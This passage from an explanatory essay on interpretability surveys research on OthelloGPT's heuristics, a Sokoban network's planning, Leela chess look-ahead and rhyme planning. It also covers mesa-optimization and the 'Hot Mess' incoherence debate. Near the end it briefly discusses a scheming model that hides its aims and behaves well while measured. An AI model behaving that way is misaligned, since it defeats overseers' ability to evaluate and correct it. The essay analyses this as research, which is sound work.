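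The critic's proposed test comes from the theory of circuits. A circuit takes inputs of one fixed size, so a method for adding numbers of any length needs a family of circuits, one for each length. If the circuits don't have to share a method, each could contain its own hard-coded answers, and the family could even solve problems that no computer program can solve. Theorists call a family uniform if a single program can generate the circuit for every size. By analogy, a collection of rules amounts to an algorithm if a short description generates all of them.

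The patterns for legal moves pass this test. A simple rule generates them by combining each of the 64 squares with each of the eight directions and each length of enemy line that leaves room for a friendly disc at the far end. This gives 672 patterns along rows and columns and 364 along diagonals, which add up to the 1,036 that the team listed. The neurons that detect these patterns could therefore be applying that one rule in parallel.

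The A4 rule fits less well, because its neuron checks only whether two squares are occupied, while an exact rule for flipping discs has to check their colours. A description of the network would have to list such shortcuts separately, along with whatever corrects them. On this evidence, OthelloGPT looks closer to an algorithm when it picks legal moves than when it works out the state of the board.

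### Sixty moves and eight layers

OthelloGPT may have to use shortcuts. A person would work out the board by replaying the game, which can take up to 60 sequential steps, but OthelloGPT has only 8 layers. It also can't simply update the finished board from the previous move, because each layer of a transformer can use only what earlier layers computed about previous moves. If the board after move 29 is complete at the end of layer 5, the computation for move 30 can't use it until layer 6, by which point the board after move 30 should already be finished.

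The network therefore has to build each board from unfinished versions of earlier ones, and it makes sense to do that with rules that are probably right. Maar found signs of this in the attention heads, which seem to copy each square's colour from earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the square. This approximation matched the heads' output on 81.8% of occupied squares.

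One commenter tried to design a more orderly method for a transformer of this size and came up with very little. If the obstacle is the small number of layers, OthelloGPT's shortcuts are evidence about what fits in eight layers, and weaker evidence about what training tends to produce when a network can take more steps. The limit on steps rules out replaying the game, but not every compact method, since the adding circuit doesn't need a long sequence of steps either. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found that even a model with one layer and one attention head can play Othello, so a network can evidently do a lot without replaying the game.

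### The claim that heuristics are all there is

*The Heuristics Hypothesis*, a forum post that cites both the Othello work and the bag-of-heuristics study of arithmetic, extends the idea to neural networks in general. It defines a heuristic as a "local, interpretable, and simple function" learned from the training data. Each layer contains several, and later layers use their outputs. The post claims that a bag of heuristics is "all there is", and that networks handle new situations by combining heuristics in new ways. It allows that language models may search or plan, but holds that heuristics would carry out the search.

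One reader objected that the hypothesis is unfalsifiable, and the author concedes in the post that an unlimited bag of heuristics could describe almost anything. The author replied that the heuristics should be understandable to humans, which is easier to test. The reader answered that this does not follow from the definition, since a computer is not easy to understand even though each of its logic gates is.

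The reader suggested some limits that would turn the idea into a real hypothesis:

- Each heuristic depends on fewer than five heuristics below it and influences fewer than five above it.
- Its inputs and outputs carry at most 30 bits of information.
- People can understand it without referring to more than four others in the same layer.
- The network uses it in fewer than five different ways.

These limits make the hypothesis falsifiable. OthelloGPT would probably break the first, because a rule that changes the recorded colour of C4 can affect every later neuron that checks a line through C4. The author agreed that such limits would make the hypothesis stronger but preferred to gather more evidence first. Without them, "all there is" is more useful as advice about what to look for than as a claim about what networks contain.

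The post also warns that the evidence is biased, because researchers can find simple rules more easily than complicated data structures. *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026) shows how much this could matter. Zhang trained a transformer on six-by-six Othello, broke its computations into simpler features, and tried to describe each feature with a decision tree over a hand-written list of facts about the game. The share of features that these trees matched almost perfectly fell from 58.1% in the first layer to 1.8% in the last. More powerful classifiers helped little, and Zhang concludes that the main obstacle was the list of facts. A feature that the trees fail to match may follow a rule that nobody has written down, or no simple rule at all.

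### Two readings of the shift cipher

The discussion of *The Heuristics Hypothesis* turned to an experiment with shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places forward in the alphabet. A shift of 3 turns CAT into FDW. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) asked GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 to decode seven-letter words written this way. GPT-4 failed completely at most shifts when it answered without writing out its steps. When it worked through the word in writing, one letter at a time, its average accuracy rose to 32%.

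The cipher is useful because it separates how common a problem is from how hard it is. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in online text, since people use it to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions. It is also the hardest to decode by counting through the alphabet. A shift of n takes n steps backward or 26 − n steps forward, and the smaller of these two numbers is largest when n is 13.

Suppose each step has a 1% chance of going wrong. A seven-letter word would then come out right 93% of the time at shifts of 1 and 25, 43% of the time at a shift of 12, and 40% of the time at 13. GPT-4's accuracy also fell from shift 1 to shift 12 and recovered towards 25, but it jumped at 13. For shifts of 20 to 23, many of its wrong letters matched the result of counting the right number of places in the wrong direction.

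Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that the models combine memorization with "noisy reasoning", a general procedure that sometimes goes wrong. On this reading, the jump at 13 comes from memorization and the fall with distance comes from the procedure. *The Heuristics Hypothesis* offers another reading, in which the network has separate rules for turning b into a, c into b and so on, and a limited ability to chain them. This would also make long shifts harder.

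The two readings are close, because a network that can chain the same 26 rules for any shift is following an algorithm, "move back one letter, n times", though one that sometimes fails. If it has separate rules for each shift, it is a bag of heuristics. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases by accuracy, but they could look inside a network for the single-letter rules and check whether different shifts share them.

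GPT-4 was nearly perfect when the same task used numbers instead of letters, so its difficulty with letters was not a general inability to follow the procedure. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested ways of writing better prompts on several models and found the largest gains on the less common shifts. The paper suggests that the prompts helped by explaining how to wrap around the end of the alphabet.

### Telling a bag from an algorithm

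High accuracy alone doesn't show that a network has learned a world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that a lookup table could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly without containing anything worth calling a model of the game.

A better indication is the length of the shortest description that reproduces what the network does. Counting neurons is a poor way to measure this length, because a network can spread one computation over many equivalent parts. Schiffman's *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (2026) found that networks trained on modular addition do this if training continues after they have formed a compact solution. Singh and colleagues came closer to a proper test when they replaced OthelloGPT's rule-like neurons with decision trees and the network still predicted legal moves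 well. But they fitted each tree separately, so the description was still a long list of rules. A stricter test would generate all the replacement rules from one template.

Reuse of parts also counts in favour of calling a set of rules an algorithm. OthelloGPT has some reuse. Nanda observes in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that many early circuits together build one model of the board, which many later circuits use. But the A4 neuron isn't reused for similar lines elsewhere on the board, which other neurons handle.

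The most practical test is to give the network inputs outside its training range. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 numbers. All reached perfect accuracy, but each learned one of two methods, depending on its random starting weights. Networks that needed both attention layers could sort much longer lists almost perfectly, while networks that needed only the first could not. The one-layer method also failed on short lists of consecutive numbers, which almost never came up in training, so unusual inputs of a familiar length can expose the difference too. On the related task of finding the smallest number in a list, however, the one-layer method worked better on long lists, so a more elaborate mechanism does not reliably generalize better.

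A test on unseen examples from within the training range is weaker. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained transformers to convert numbers below 1,000 into other bases. The networks scored 99.83% on unseen combinations of number and base, but the researchers note that this "does not prove unbounded algorithmic generalization".

OthelloGPT cannot play on a larger board, but researchers can still vary the games. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. A network that replayed the game exactly would be as reliable at move 58 as at move 5, so the increase fits the use of approximate rules. The paper also describes earlier work on a version trained on championship games, which accepted a move after one opening and rejected it after another,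 even when both led to the same board. When researchers replaced a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The version trained on random games did not have this problem, which suggests that the variety of the training games affects how general the network's method is.

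## Networks that plan, and whether they pursue one goal

The puzzle Sokoban rewards planning, unlike OthelloGPT's training task, which was only to predict legal moves. In Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The agent cannot pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make a level unsolvable.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a network that learned Sokoban by trial and error. Training gave it 1 point for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing a level, and subtracted 0.1 for every step. Nobody gave it a search procedure or the rules of the game. Its three layers each run three times before every move, and their activity carries over to the next move, so it falls under the exception that *Clarifying mesa-optimization* made for recurrent networks. In earlier work on this design,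 giving the network extra computing time by feeding it the opening position ten times before it acted raised the solve rate by 4.7%.

### How the Sokoban network builds a plan

The network stores its plan as a map. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels and classed 59 of them as "path channels". If a "box right" channel is strongly active at a square, a box that reaches it will usually go right. A route that runs down two squares and then right two squares appears as two active squares in a "down" channel and two in a "right" channel. Some channels cover roughly the next 10 moves and others cover moves 10 to 50, so the plan can represent two boxes crossing the same square in different directions at different times.

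The network forms its plan using small filters, grids of weights that it applies identically at every square. Some filters detect boxes and targets and activate a few squares beside each one. Others copy this activity to the next square along, so a path grows forward from each box and another grows backward from each target until the two paths meet. The filters that turn a path are weaker than those that extend it straight, so a path turns mainly when it cannot continue straight.

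Walls produce negative activity. The same filters carry it back along the path, which erases the last few steps and lets another branch grow. If two directions are active at one square, each suppresses the other, and the slightly stronger one soon suppresses the other completely. When the researchers cut the connections between two competing directions, both routes stayed active.

The researchers also tested the pruning directly. In one level, a path growing back from the target ran into a wall, and negative activity spread from the wall to the last junction, where the other branch took over. When they forced the activity at the wall to be positive, the network kept the blocked branch and planned a path through the wall. In a larger test on 512 levels, the same change prevented pruning in 85.1% of cases in the long-range channels and 48.9% in the short-range ones, where negative activity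 also has other uses.

To test whether the path channels hold the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the information those channels carried over from the previous step, leaving only what the network could compute afresh. The solve rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels. The comparison is slightly unfair because there are more path channels, but erasing a random 37 of them still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

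The strongest evidence for this account is that it led to a repair. The network, trained only on 10×10 boards, failed a 40×40 level because the activity faded after 10 to 15 squares. When the researchers scaled up the weights that update and extend the plan, the network solved the level. The paper's main text gives the scaling factor as 1.4, but its appendix reports that 1.2 worked and 1.4 trapped the plan in a loop. The network's output stage fits only the original board size, so a small probe had to convert the activity into moves.

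Each filter is the kind of local rule a bag of heuristics would contain. But the network applies the same filters at every square, whereas the OthelloGPT neuron served only the line from A4. Together, the filters carry out a procedure with a short description. The researchers found the same main components in four more networks they trained from different random starting weights.

### Whether this is a mesa-optimizer

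Based on their network, Taufeeque and colleagues answer "in the affirmative" the question of whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist. The 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer requires both search and an explicitly represented objective. The evidence for search is good. The network represents competing routes at the same time and drops those that fail, and changing its internal activity changes which route it keeps.

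The objective is harder to find. Taufeeque and colleagues propose that it is the strength of the path activity, which they compare to a value function, an estimate of how much reward an action will bring. Targets raise this activity, obstacles lower it, and the network follows the strongest path. But the activity does not reflect the 0.1 penalty for each step in training. The network usually takes the shorter route only because paths grow a few squares at a time and the shorter one connects first.

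An experiment shows this. The researchers started the network with two partly drawn routes in its activity, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing two squares. It chose the longer route. When the long route was missing three squares and the short one was missing two, it chose the short one.

The network can ignore the step cost and still count as a mesa-optimizer, because a mesa-objective can differ from the base objective. A more serious problem is that a path's strength depends on things unrelated to how good its outcome is. Straight paths gain more activity than winding ones, and in one example "down" beats "right" in a tie because the weights for "down" happen to be larger. The network also has no separate part that scores a finished plan, since the same activity serves as both the plan and its score.

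A defender could reply that a route-finder needs only a yes-or-no objective, "the box reaches a target", and that several channels do mark the targets. That seems a fair reading of the definition, and the network satisfies it. A stricter reading requires something that could rank any plan, which the network has not been shown to have. The account also explains the routes of individual boxes much better than the solution to the whole level. Taufeeque and colleagues cannot explain how the network decides when to switch between boxes, and moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason.

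### Chess look-ahead and its override

Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine, normally combines a network with a hand-written tree search. The network alone is a transformer with 15 layers and no recurrence, which makes planning less likely. Jenner and colleagues nonetheless found look-ahead in it in 2024, using puzzles with a single winning line in which the player moves, the opponent replies, and the player moves again.

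They replaced the network's activity one square at a time with activity from a slightly altered board. Replacing it on the square where the player's second move would land had an unusually large effect on the probability of the correct first move. An attention head passes information from that square to the square where the first move lands, and cutting this one link also made the correct move much less likely. These tests cover only the winning line, so they show that the network represents future moves, but not that it compares several lines and picks the best.

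To test whether the look-ahead decides the move, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would play after each layer if the later layers contributed nothing. They collected 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the network's final output was a different move. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate. In 87.3% of them the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead.

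The look-ahead was still working in these positions. A probe could identify the player's second move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. In 61.6% of forgotten puzzles, cutting the single link described above did more damage than cutting the other 4,095 links in the same attention head. In 63.4% of them, the winning move was still the network's first choice after the last attention step, so only the final MLP layer could have changed it.

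Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. They used hand-written measures from an older chess engine to score the moves that each layer favoured, and found that the late layers put increasing weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. They then added a fixed direction to the network's activity at layer 13 to make it give less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

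The steering intervention does more than remove an override, because on a general set of puzzles it also let the network solve 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. It may make the network play more boldly, which helps with puzzles because their solutions are often sacrifices. With the intervention, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed, but failed 129 it had previously solved. The recovery rate is weaker evidence of an override than the finding that look-ahead keeps working while the last layers change the move.

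Leela's network is trained to match how often a tree search visits each move. When the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the winning move. The training target therefore favored the winning move over the safe one, and the network failed to match it, probably because caution that helps in ordinary games carried over to rare positions where it doesn't.

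Leela's network has a second output that estimates who will win. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, this estimate was higher after the winning move than after the move the network chose. If the estimate is the closest thing the network has to an internal objective, the network's chosen moves in those puzzles did not maximize it. This fits a suspicion from the early debate about mesa-optimization that capable systems might not divide cleanly into an objective and the abilities used to pursue it.

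### Planning a rhyme

Language models write one token at a time, but some represent a later word well before they reach it. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model began the next line. When they injected a different word there, the model ended the next line with that word in 70% of cases across 25 poems. However, they found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

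Newer measurements suggest this ability varies between models. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could predict the coming rhyme from activity at the line break in the largest models of three families. But when they replaced that activity with activity from a poem with another rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme, in up to 63% of samples. The others, including a Llama model with 70 billion weights, relied on the rhyming word of the first line instead. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) made a similar swap in much smaller models, and it changed the rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the swap.

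A plan should also shape the words that lead up to its goal. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) found a simple case in Qwen-3 models, where features for "accountant" made the model write "an" instead of "a". In couplets, they could often steer the larger models towards a new rhyme, but the words before it did not lead up to that rhyme any better than the original words had. Planning grew with model size, so weak results in small models are a poor guide to much larger ones. Representing one or two words in advance is also a much weaker form of planning than searching through many possible lines for the best one.

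### Steady aims and the "hot mess" measure

Even a network that plans might pursue different things on different occasions. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure this from behaviour. They ran a model on the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result lies from the correct one, and variance is how much individual results scatter around that average. The main measure, "error-incoherence", is variance divided by error. A score of 0 means the model fails in the same way every time, as it would if it consistently pursued the wrong goal. A score of 1 means its failures follow no pattern.

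Suppose a model writes a program that must pass one test, scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If it passes in 6 runs out of 10, its average score is 0.6. The squared bias is then (1 − 0.6)² = 0.4² = 0.16, and the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

| Runs passed | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.0 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.6 |
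| 9 of 10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.9 |

In this invented example, the score always equals the pass rate, so the best of the three models is also the most "incoherent". The study's measure for programming tasks works the same way, averaged over many tests. Its main measure for multiple-choice questions uses probabilities and has no exact link to the pass rate.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more their errors came from variance. Difficulty does not fully explain this, because long attempts at a question were more incoherent than short attempts at the same question, even though accuracy barely differed. Length may not be the cause either, since a model may reason for longer because it is unsure. A larger reasoning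 budget slightly reduced incoherence in all but one of the models.

Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions and somewhat more incoherent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate an optimizer step by step as it approached the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these transformers grew, bias fell faster than variance, which the researchers interpret as learning the right objective sooner than learning to pursue it reliably. They conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for, and that developers should worry relatively more about training systems on badly chosen goals.

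The forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that this conclusion uses "incoherence" in two senses. The word ordinarily implies that an agent cannot pursue a goal effectively, but in the study it means the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias, however rare the errors are. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost perfectly "incoherent" and also extremely competent. The post also argues that a model hiding its aims could look friendly for as long as anyone was measuring it, and that its few errors could look incoherent.

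Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the study's authors, replied that the model in this example would be much less worrying than one with the reverse figures. Any unintended goal it pursued would probably change from one run to the next, he argued, while consistent scheming would show up as bias. He agreed that parts of the accompanying blog post were sloppy and revised it to state that the measure concerns only variance's share of the error. In another reply, the authors' side conceded that the word "coherence" had confused readers and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise.

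The critic is right about the word, and the revision mostly fixes the problem. The reply about schemers is less convincing, because a hidden aim produces bias only in tasks where the model acts on it. A model that behaves well during testing adds nothing to either term. Also, a model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question every time has a high bias, but this probably reflects a misconception rather than a goal of its own.

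Variable errors are some evidence against a very capable system with one fixed wrong objective, as a commenter on the critical post argued, since such a system should usually fail in the same direction. But they don't establish what mechanism produced them. An agent that searches for the best strategy in a game like rock-paper-scissors should vary its moves, and its losses will vary with them. Conversely, if Leela always plays its top choice, it makes the same mistake every time it meets a given forgotten puzzle. It then scores 0 for incoherence, as a system with one wrong goal would, even though the mistake comes from an internal conflict between look-ahead and caution.

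Consistent behaviour can also mislead observers about what a system aims at. Taufeeque and colleagues edited a half-finished plan inside the Sokoban network and showed that it does not count steps, although anyone watching it take short routes would reasonably conclude that it does.
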